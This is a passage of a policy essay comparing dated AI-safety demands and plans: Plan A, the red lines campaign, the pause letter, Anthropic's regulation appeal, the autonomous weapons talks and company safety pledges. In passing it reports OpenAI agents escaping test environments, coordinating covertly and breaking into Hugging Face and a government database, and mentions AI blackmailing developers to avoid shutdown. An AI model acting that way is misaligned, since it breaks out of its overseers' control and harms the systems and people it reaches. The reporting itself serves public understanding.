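A later arrival would cause different problems. If superintelligence were not otherwise due until about 2040, a 2029 agreement could lapse just as countries came to need it, because Alexander expects such an agreement to last only a decade or two. The early pause would also have sacrificed a great deal for little benefit. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), supports serious work on the plan, but says that adopting it would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

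The dates in a plan can also conflict, as with the cap on robots. The countries in the scenario limit the growth in robots in 2032, partly to soften the economic shock of automation, but the reviewer's median forecast for a large shock to employment, without regulation, is 2031. The reviewer suggests separating the cap from the main agreement. A government can adopt a measure against unemployment without waiting for China to accept inspections.

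### What if progress stalls?

Several readers of Astral Codex Ten complained that the authors had said little about what to do if AI progress slowed down. One wanted to know how the ideal plan changes with the observed rate of progress, and assumed that the authors could adapt it. Another thought the political powers the plan requires would do harm if the danger never came. Alexander's essay hardly addresses these complaints. He writes that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, then he was wrong about everything and the plan doesn't matter.

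A training pause and an inspection system would have costs even if nothing dangerous were coming, and the size of those costs depends on the design. A reader who doubts that superintelligence is near asked whether the plan sets a ceiling on capabilities or slows all progress. This reader would accept a ceiling, because slow progress would never reach it. Plan A's moving ceiling has this advantage in principle, but the initial pause and the restrictions on algorithms would constrain companies even if progress were slow.

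The AI Futures Project gave a more direct answer when a reader asked what would happen if investment collapsed or energy and chips ran short. It said a funding winter was possible but that it did not expect one, because AI companies were close to automating their own research. It had included the physical bottlenecks in its model, and they did not slow growth enough to change the story. This is a reason to think a stall is unlikely, but it doesn't cover what a president should do if one happens after the treaty is in force.

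Tom Davidson, quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, suggests that if the agreement collapsed, companies could race ahead faster than they ever would have without it. A shortage of computing power might by default have prevented any sudden acceleration, but Plan A lets computing power grow for years while holding back capabilities. Kokotajlo accepts that companies might have 10 or 100 times as much computing power by then. Davidson adds that safety research would also have advanced, so a faster race might not be more dangerous. Plan A proposes to make the growth reversible by having China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could destroy them if the deal failed. This depends on two governments destroying enormously valuable machines during a crisis, which is untested.

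Other commentators would delay the restrictions until there is evidence. The sceptical reader promised to support some international agreement if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10%, put more than 20% of people out of work, or created a security threat such as a new bioweapon. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, similarly proposed that sceptics and people who expect superintelligence soon agree on triggers in advance. Those who expect it soon would accept because they think the triggers will occur, and sceptics would accept because they think they won't.

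Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and who would honour it, since people have already rushed past many supposed red lines. Timing is also a problem, because the forecast puts only about a year between the Automated Coder and superintelligence in an unrestrained race, and unemployment might not reach 20% before the end of that year. A government that waited for it would have little or no lead time left.

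### Plans without a calendar

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who criticised drafts of the scenario, recommended removing all the dates so that readers would not fixate on 2040. Mowshowitz disagreed because critics would then have mocked the scenario for having no dates. Two other plans for delaying superintelligence, neither written as a story, have no calendar dates.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, proposed a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Governments would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people had developed and put in place proper safeguards. The treaty would restrict large-scale training and dangerous research, and have inspectors track chips. MIRI bases its case on the size of the danger, and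 asks how governments should respond even if the chance of extinction were only 10%. If that argument works, it works whether superintelligence is due in 2028 or 2045, so revised forecasts would not weaken it. But the proposal gives legislators no way to tell when negotiations have become too slow.

MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree about how long a halt would hold. The AI Futures Project sketches an indefinite halt, Plan S, which it thinks might be better than Plan A, but it says Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". One commenter suggested destroying chip factories and the machines that equip them, so that countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild if the halt failed. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but it worried that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips, which would give little advantage under Plan A, could matter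 a great deal when nobody else had many.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year period instead of a date. Countries would immediately create laws and institutions strong enough to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, and then set up international oversight. The 20 years would start when the measures take effect. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, argued again for a ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026).

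Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, did the reverse in January 2025. Hobbhahn supposed that AI able to replace a top AI researcher might arrive in about 2027, and asked others what companies would have to do by then. The priorities included keeping the AI's reasoning readable to people, monitoring and containing the AI, and protecting it from theft. None had its own date, but companies could start on all of them without a treaty, which suits a lead time of about two years. The assumed year looked early at the time, but it now matches the AI Futures Project's main forecast. Hobbhahn's first reaction to Plan A, as Mowshowitz quotes it, was that too many unlikely things had to go right. On reflection, Hobbhahn attributed this to the difficulty of the problem and called it a good plan.

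The table sets these plans side by side, with the lead time that each allows for its first measures.

| Plan | Threshold | Assumed arrival | First dated step | Implied lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040*, Plan A | Automated AI research, then superintelligence | 2030, or early 2031 for superintelligence | 2029: declare chips and pause training | About one year |
| MIRI's proposed agreement | Superintelligence | No single year | None | Not stated |
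| ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence | No single year | None: start at once | Not stated; the delay lasts 20 years |
| Hobbhahn's call for a plan | AI that can replace a top AI researcher | About 2027 | None: start at once | About two years from January 2025 |

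## What came of the call for red lines by the end of 2026?

It is too early to check most of the dates in these plans, but the deadline in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is less than four weeks away. Governments have not reached the agreement the call asked for. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking them to begin discussions on something much looser. In the 14 months between the call and his request, governments did start to treat the control of advanced AI as a matter for heads of state and the Security Council. The campaign may deserve some credit for that, though probably not most of it.

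### Who signed and what they asked for

Three organisations launched the call: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, which advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN's 80th anniversary meeting. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed at launch, according to the press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). By mid-2026, more than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed.

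Some signatories work for companies that the red lines would bind, including Jakub Pachocki and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. One such company, the Chinese AI developer Z.ai, signed the call itself. Kokotajlo signed too. But the organisers invited only individuals and organisations to sign, so no government had promised anything.

A red line, in the campaign's sense, is a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to allow in any circumstances. The organisers' examples include a ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, which limits how people may use it, and a ban on systems that copy themselves without permission, which limits what developers may build. The organisers endorse none of these examples and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. They also leave the form of the agreement open, though enforcement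 would probably combine a treaty, national regulators and an international body that checks compliance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Some of the proposed lines were much closer to ready than others. The United States and China had already agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. On the OECD's site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests marking what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then using test cases to shrink the grey area between them. Self-replication suits this method because it involves identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is harder to define this way, since an AI that looks for more computing power to finish a user's task might or might not count. The campaign set the same deadline for all the lines, although a timetable based on readiness would have given them separate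 dates.

### Why the end of 2026?

The call itself gives almost no argument for the date. It warns that control over AI will become increasingly difficult "in the coming years" and that governments must act before the window closes, but this could as easily justify a deadline of 2027 or 2029. The press release repeats the point about the window and adds that companies' newest models are approaching dangerous levels of capability, which is a reason to act soon but doesn't explain the choice of 2026.

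The forecast of self-replicating AI appears only in the campaign's FAQ. It comes from safety evaluations that Google DeepMind published in 2024, so it was already old when the campaign began. The organisers kept the forecast when they updated the page in 2026. If it had set the date, one would expect them to check whether it still held.

The diplomatic calendar that the organisers' next steps follow explains the end-of-2026 deadline better than the forecast does. The forecast mostly supports a date they could have reached without it. The calendar left states 15 months to define the red lines, negotiate a text and set up inspections. In answering doubters, the organisers cite successful treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention and give a year for each, but they don't say how long the negotiations took.

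### September 2025 to July 2026

The UN General Assembly created its two new bodies on AI in August 2025, a month before the campaign launched, on the recommendation of a 2024 UN report, according to Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to all 193 member states, but neither can make rules.

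The organisers had hoped to use both, and also wanted states to endorse a first set of red lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026. At the summit Guterres announced the panel's 40 members, according to United Nations in India's *India AI Impact Summit*. The meeting also led to a New Delhi Declaration, which Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, count as a sign of growing international engagement. For Delhi, the campaign's own list of achievements includes a workshop it held during the summit but no endorsement by governments.

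The campaign's main activity in these months was workshops, and it held six in five countries within half a year. It was also in contact with diplomats from more than 20 countries. One workshop took place alongside the Athens Roundtable, a larger conference in London that The Future Society had partly built on the campaign. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) puts attendance at the conference at over 140. The organisers report that the same six dangers came up independently at every workshop: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and harm to children. They take this as a sign that countries could agree, but the campaign convened all six workshops and presumably chose many of the guests, which weakens the evidence.

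In June the scientific panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to the timeline in UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The campaign had proposed that the Dialogue consult scientists, companies and the public on red lines and then list them in an outcome document. But GDN Online reported that the aim was to discuss how to set rules, not to forge a treaty. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists what Guterres announced there, none of it a prohibition: a pledge on child safety, a fund, a network for training and expertise, and an initiative on AI's environmental effects.

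Guterres used the campaign's argument about timing but not its end-of-2026 deadline. "The door is still open. It will not stay open long," he told delegates, according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance*.

### September 2026

In July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident was close enough to the campaign's example of self-replication to make the danger look much less hypothetical, though the agents did not replicate themselves.

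On 7 September the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, asked the countries that host AI development, and those in its supply chain, to agree on international red lines. He told the Human Rights Council that everyone accepted the need for governance, "but where is the action?" According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, his most concrete remark was that AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. This is close to a definition of a red line, and by Türk's standard companies had already crossed it.

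Two weeks later, on 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published a joint appeal to keep the most advanced models under human control. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported it at its launch (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 21 countries and the European Commission were calling for mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body. By 24 September, more than 27 heads of state and government had signed. This was the closest governments came to the campaign's idea of a coalition of willing states, but they asked for tests and oversight, whereas the campaign had asked for bans.

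AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

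The main obstacle was also clear at the Council meeting, where Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance" and China took the opposite position. President Trump had meanwhile been promoting "super intelligence", according to Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026). Earlier in 2026 the campaign had counted US Vice President JD Vance among the leaders who had voiced support for binding international guardrails. That seems a very generous reading of his views, given the American position in September.

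Washington did support some agreements. It reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, and Trump brought together executives who signed a September agreement that dealt mainly with self-regulation. Neither includes the international enforcement that the campaign wanted.

The campaign's organisers responded on 24 September with AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued jointly with the group that hosts the AI Safety Connect events. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself. The statement mentions the end-of-2026 date once, as something the organisers had asked for a year earlier. It calls on governments to limit recursive self-improvement until it is safe, using one common threshold that independent experts verify instead of thresholds that companies set and judge for themselves. It also makes demands on liability, access for auditors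 and incident reporting. It calls on governments to open negotiations "now" but sets no new deadline.

This changes the method as well as the subject, because a limit on recursive self-improvement is triggered by a capability threshold instead of a calendar date. States would still have to agree on how to measure that threshold before AI reaches it, which could happen within a year on the AI Futures Project's current dates.

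### The Paris Call and Guterres's one-year appeal

France tried again on 9 November with the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), in which governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, one of the three organisations behind the red lines campaign, complained that the text lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

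Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron suggested, as a means of enforcement, that countries make acceptance of the Paris principles a condition of access to their markets. By then 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, argued that a country buying access to an AI model should be able, as a condition of the sale, to cut it off in an emergency. Neither idea requires American consent to a treaty, so both may be more practical than the inspection body in the campaign's plan. A small country's threat to stop buying is unlikely to worry a large AI company much unless other countries join in.

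Both spoke at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, where Guterres proposed what has become the next deadline. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported the same deadline. Guterres suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

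The appeal also has a weaker form. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News story carried by allAfrica, quoted the request as a call for states to "begin discussions", which is very different from finishing a framework within a year. When Guterres raised the subject again at the Security Council the next day, he spoke of "working toward" a framework, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

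Guterres's date falls about eleven months after the campaign's, but it is for a different goal. The campaign wanted a list of things that nobody may do, while Guterres wants common testing methods, transparency requirements, independent evaluation and help for poorer countries. A state could accept all of these without banning anything. Testing would still be useful for red lines, a step the campaign's timetable skipped, because inspectors cannot enforce a ban on a capability they cannot measure.

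Guterres did not work back from a forecast either. He argued that AI is developing faster than governments can respond, and that systems were behaving in ways their developers had not always anticipated. Five of the AI Futures Project's six methods in November put the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If states finish a framework in late November 2027, it would arrive at about the same time or later, and they would still have to put it into force. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so he will not be there to press for it.

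### Where things stand in December 2026

The campaign's own list of next steps is a fairer test than the full demand, because it asks for less.

| Step the campaign proposed | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pioneering countries promote red lines in the G7, G20 and BRICS | More than 27 leaders signed the Finnish–Norwegian appeal, and 18 signed the Paris Call; both centre on testing and oversight |
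| The UN panel publishes a brief on red lines | The panel published briefs on AI agents and on countries' capacity to test AI |
| States endorse first red lines in India, February 2026 | The New Delhi Declaration; the campaign reports only a workshop |
| The Geneva dialogue lists red lines in an outcome document, July 2026 | The dialogue met, with a discussion of rules as its aim |
| A UN resolution or ministerial statement opens the way to treaty negotiations, end of 2026 | Guterres asked states to begin discussions on a risk framework |

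Talks on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples, are separate and have their own dates. On the campaign's other examples, governments have produced several statements of intent but no binding rule. A resolution could still appear before 31 December, but it would only invite negotiations.

### Did the date fail, or did it help?

The campaign fell far short of what the call literally asked for by the end of 2026. States have not agreed on which red lines they want, let alone how to enforce them.

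A more generous reading is that nobody expected a working treaty in 15 months, and the date was meant to get the subject onto the agenda. On this view the campaign did well. Within a year the UN's rights chief was asking for red lines by name, dozens of leaders were calling for control of advanced models, and the Security Council had held a meeting on losing control of them. Both readings can be true, because a campaign can miss its target and still move people towards it. But the second is right only if the campaign helped bring about these events, and there is little evidence that it did.

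The incidents are a much better explanation for September. The leaders' appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers near the beginning to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Euronews likewise traced the prominence of AI at the General Assembly to cases of the technology escaping human control and to warnings from company insiders. The Paris Call lists efforts it builds on, including the 2024 Seoul summit, the Security Council meeting and the leaders' appeal, but does not list the Global Call among them. Even Türk's choice of words may owe little to the campaign, since Türk's office had recommended bans on some uses of AI in 2021 and scientists from China and the West had called for red lines in 2024.

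The campaign probably had some influence that is hard to see from outside. When the incidents made ministers want something to propose, their diplomats who had attended the campaign's workshops would have had definitions and examples ready. That would be an effect of the workshops, though, which could have been held without a deadline.

The simplest evidence of how much the date itself mattered would be a count of General Assembly speeches for September 2025. Reported counts rise from five in 2022 to 128 in 2026, or from three in 2017 to 135 in 2026 in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Neither pair shows whether the rise came before the campaign, during its first ten months or only after the July break-in. A steady rise through the spring of 2026 would suggest that the campaign was the cause, while a sudden rise in August would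 point to the incidents.

If the campaign's workshops influenced governments, the countries that took part should have signed the leaders' appeal sooner than similar countries that did not. The evidence from the published names is mixed. Denmark is listed as both a workshop participant and one of the first signatories. Finland and Norway, which started the appeal, are not among the participants the campaign names, though it names only some of them.

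The best evidence would be the drafts and correspondence behind the leaders' appeal and the Bridgetown summit, or interviews with the officials who wrote them. If officials had argued that they needed something to show before the end of 2026, the deadline would have had a real effect. If they had never heard of it, the campaign's supporters would have to rely on the workshops as evidence of its effect.

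## What followed when earlier dated demands and promises came due?

People attached dates to demands about AI well before the red lines call. In 2023 a campaign group asked for a pause in AI training, and the UN Secretary-General asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2024 Anthropic asked governments for regulation. None of them got everything they asked for by their deadlines. AI companies have also set dates for their own safety work, and one such pledge, made in Seoul, was noticeably more successful.

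### A six-month pause, March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. The letter called for every AI company to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. If they could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose one. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people signed.

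The letter contains no forecast. It argued that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks while nobody, including their makers, could reliably control them. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said it was assuming that AGI was possible and would come sooner than many expected, but it gave no year. Neither text explains why the pause should last six months. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters and liability for harm, and the institute admitted that this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A pause long enough to complete it would probably have lasted years. The institute's only argument for a short pause was that other countries could not catch up in six months, which is unrelated to how long the safety work would take.

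It was also unclear which of the companies' projects would break the pause. The institute suggested measuring a system's power by the amount of computation used to train it, but gave no figure.

Some people who shared the institute's worries rejected the idea. Fortune (2023) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google that year to warn about AI, thought the research would happen in China instead. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, called it a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to stop unless everyone else does.

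Events in May 2023 fitted Pichai's description. Google (2023) announced that its next model, Gemini, was in training and already showed abilities that earlier models lacked. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023), Altman told a US Senate hearing on 16 May that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months. The Decoder concluded that Google should therefore have the most powerful system later that year. Altman's statement covered only one model at one company, so it fell far short of a verifiable pause.

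Organisers and signatories of the six-month pause letter gave several accounts of its results. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the psychologist Gary Marcus complained that there had been plenty of talk but no new laws. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, wrote that supporters had wanted to see how people would respond, and that the public had turned out to be very worried. In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make people feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down.

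By that standard the letter did quite well. Senators held hearings, and polls showed that most Americans wanted some kind of slowdown. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) likewise concluded that the organisers had failed to get a pause but might be winning a longer battle over public opinion. Still, Tegmark gave this explanation only after the six months were up, so a legislator who took the demand literally in March would not have learned until September that one of its main organisers did not.

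Tegmark said in the interview that the latest prediction for AGI was 2026, with superintelligence expected within a year of that, though he didn't claim to know when either would happen. The three years until 2026 might have been enough time to pass laws, which he also wanted, but the forecast has no visible connection with a six-month pause.

A year after the letter, the institute's executive director wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and had if anything sped up (Aguirre, 2024). Aguirre welcomed the regulation that had followed, including a US executive order, a declaration by 28 countries at the first AI safety summit and the EU's AI Act. The letter cannot have caused all of this, since the EU had already proposed its Act in 2021.

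The institute's larger petition, from 2025, sets no date. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. The demand therefore cannot expire, and its supporters never have to defend a particular number of months.

### Anthropic's eighteen months, October 2024

Anthropic made a more modest demand in *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, which asked governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months, by April 2026. The company wanted AI developers to be required to publish their safety policies and risk test results, with some way of verifying what they published. It also wanted incentives for developers to make those policies effective, and a small number of simple rules. Anthropic preferred a federal law but doubted that Congress would act quickly enough, so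 it suggested that states legislate too.

The calendar date applied only to the law, while the requirements in the safety policies would depend on what models could do. Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, in place since September 2023, requires the company to adopt stricter safeguards when a model reaches a defined level of capability. This division is sensible because legislators need a deadline, and nobody could say in 2024 when a particular model would become dangerous.

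Of the three demands, this one rests most clearly on a forecast. About a year earlier, Anthropic had warned that AI models might pose real risks in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons within two to three years, which meant between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026. The eighteen-month deadline, April 2026, fell in the middle of that period. Anthropic didn't show that it had calculated the deadline from the forecast, and the match may be a coincidence. If it was deliberate, a government that used all eighteen months could easily have acted after the risks arrived.

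Anthropic used test scores to argue that the danger was getting close. The share of real software problems that AI systems could solve on the SWE-bench test had risen from 2% to 49% in a year. The best AI score on the hardest part of GPQA, a science test on which human experts score 81%, had risen from 39% to 77% in ten months.

The forecast held up well, at least for hacking. In April 2026, just as the eighteen months ran out, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls unprecedented. Regulation moved more slowly. California and New York had passed transparency laws, and Illinois passed one in early 2026, according to Amodei's June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Congress had passed no such law. In September, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members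 had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow.

The state laws covered roughly the easiest part of the appeal to grant. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. Anthropic had offered its own policy as the prototype, so it got much of the disclosure it wanted in three states. It did not get a federal law or much pressure on companies to make their policies good.

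The Trump administration did act once the danger was visible. In June 2026, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, it effectively restricted the release of Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. The group calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. These restrictions, improvised two months after a shock, look much like the badly designed, knee-jerk regulation that Anthropic warned in 2024 might result from delay.

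In the June essay, Amodei wrote that transparency measures were not enough, though they had felt like all that was possible, and worried that officials were still at least a year behind the technology. He also defended having asked for so little, arguing that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and a law written ahead of time might have missed the main ones. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own policy. He wrote that a company that fixes its safety requirements in advance will very likely spend 95% of its effort on requirements that matter very little.

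This is a real problem for any deadline set well ahead of a capability, and the argument is also convenient for a company that would have had to obey the law. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. He wants outside testers to examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and he wants governments to be able to block a model's release. Anthropic's (2026) framework for federal law adds that states should keep their powers unless Congress passes a strong law. Amodei's essay does not give Congress a new date.

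### A treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026

António Guterres first asked for this treaty by 2026 in the United Nations policy paper *A New Agenda for Peace* (July 2023). Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision, and he recommended that states "conclude, by 2026" a legally binding ban on those that work without human control. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots quoted this recommendation with approval. The Red Cross joined the appeal in October, and UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes their request for leaders to launch negotiations and finish them by 2026.

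Guterres worried that the weapons would spread before any rules existed; the date did not come from a forecast of AI progress. Arms Control Today's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* reported that his 2024 study of governments' views found a strong sense that time was running out for preventive action. The year also suited the diplomatic calendar. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, called the end of 2026 a critical juncture because the mandate of the UN's expert group on these weapons would expire and the convention under which it worked would hold a review conference.

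That expert group had a smaller job than the one Guterres wanted done. According to SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international security*, it had three years to draft elements of an agreement by consensus, without prejudging whether the agreement would be binding. Guterres wanted states to settle that question, and the consensus rule gave every country a veto. In August 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) argued that states needed to negotiate in a new forum to meet the deadline, but states kept the main talks where they were.

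In September 2026 governments agreed a text on lethal autonomous weapons. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported that Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. By then countries were already using weapons that can select and attack targets unaided, so the treaty was partly too late. The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Three years earlier, Guterres had wanted the negotiations finished by this point. He urged delegates to move towards negotiating a binding agreement, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026).

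He didn't get that either. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations, but the conference did not agree. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that on 21 November the conference decided only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal this year. Tegmark, whose institute also campaigns on these weapons, complained that states had agreed only to talk for a fourteenth year. Guterres's 2023 appeals called for negotiations to conclude in 2026, but ABC News describes that year as his deadline for launching them, and states missed both the original goal and this weaker one.

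The expert group did better with its own mandate, which gave it until the end of 2026 to draft a text. Governments agreed on one in September. But the convention decides by consensus, so the group could not deliver a treaty that some of its members opposed. That rule still applies, so the new 2028 date has the same weakness.

### Safety frameworks by the Paris summit

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would assess severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level.

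The pledge did not include a forecast of when such risks would appear. Its date came straight from the summit calendar.

METR counted 12 published frameworks from the 20 signatories in March 2025, about a month after the February summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before Seoul, so the pledge did not prompt those three. The other nine are better evidence that the pledge had an effect. Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published in the first half of February 2025, and that timing is hard to explain except by the summit date.

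The frameworks varied in quality. xAI's was a draft that applied only to future models, and the company promised a revised version within three months but missed that date too. Signatories that published nothing in time, such as the French company Mistral, faced no obvious consequences. No official body was responsible for reporting on who had kept the pledge, so outsiders such as METR tracked compliance.

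California's transparency law, which Anthropic supported, later required the largest developers to publish a framework. Most of them had already written one by then, which probably made the law easier to pass.

### OpenAI's four years

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment*, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, by July 2027. OpenAI said superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive within the decade, so the deadline fell two or three years before the latest date in that range. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run many copies of it. OpenAI acknowledged that it might not succeed.

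The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company said it would continue the research, but it no longer had a team dedicated to the four-year goal.

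The plan's July 2027 deadline is still seven months away, and the plan's main tool is more plausible than it was in 2023, now that OpenAI says it has an automated research intern. But most of the time between the deadline and the forecast arrival of superintelligence has gone. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, and some of its estimates put superintelligence as early as the end of that year.

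### Interpretability by 2027

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. In April 2025, Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

In Amodei's case, the forecast clearly changed the date. He thought researchers on their current course would probably need five to ten years before they could examine a model as thoroughly as doctors examine a patient with a brain scan. But AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he feared there wouldn't be enough time. So he wanted Anthropic to put more effort into the work, and other companies and governments to help.

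On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team would move away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that can produce results within eighteen months. Complete explanation had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into readable text was going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation tools on its products, but the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

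Despite this, Amodei's goal may still be met, because detecting most of a model's problems doesn't require explaining everything about it, and a team that concentrates on detection may get there sooner. But tools too unreliable to be a primary defence are still some distance from the goal. Eighteen months from December 2026 is June 2028, and even the most generous reading of Amodei's date is the end of 2027.

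It will also be hard to tell whether Anthropic has succeeded, because judging "most problems" requires knowing how many problems a model has. The 2025 essay describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams had to find it. Amodei could have made the goal measurable by setting a target success rate over many such exercises, but he did not.

### Owners, products and checks

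The table compares the cases by whether someone who could meet the date was responsible for it, whether they had to deliver something definite, and whether anybody would check.

| Case | Owner | Product | Check at the date | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | None: no company had agreed | A pause, with no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4" | None | No pause |
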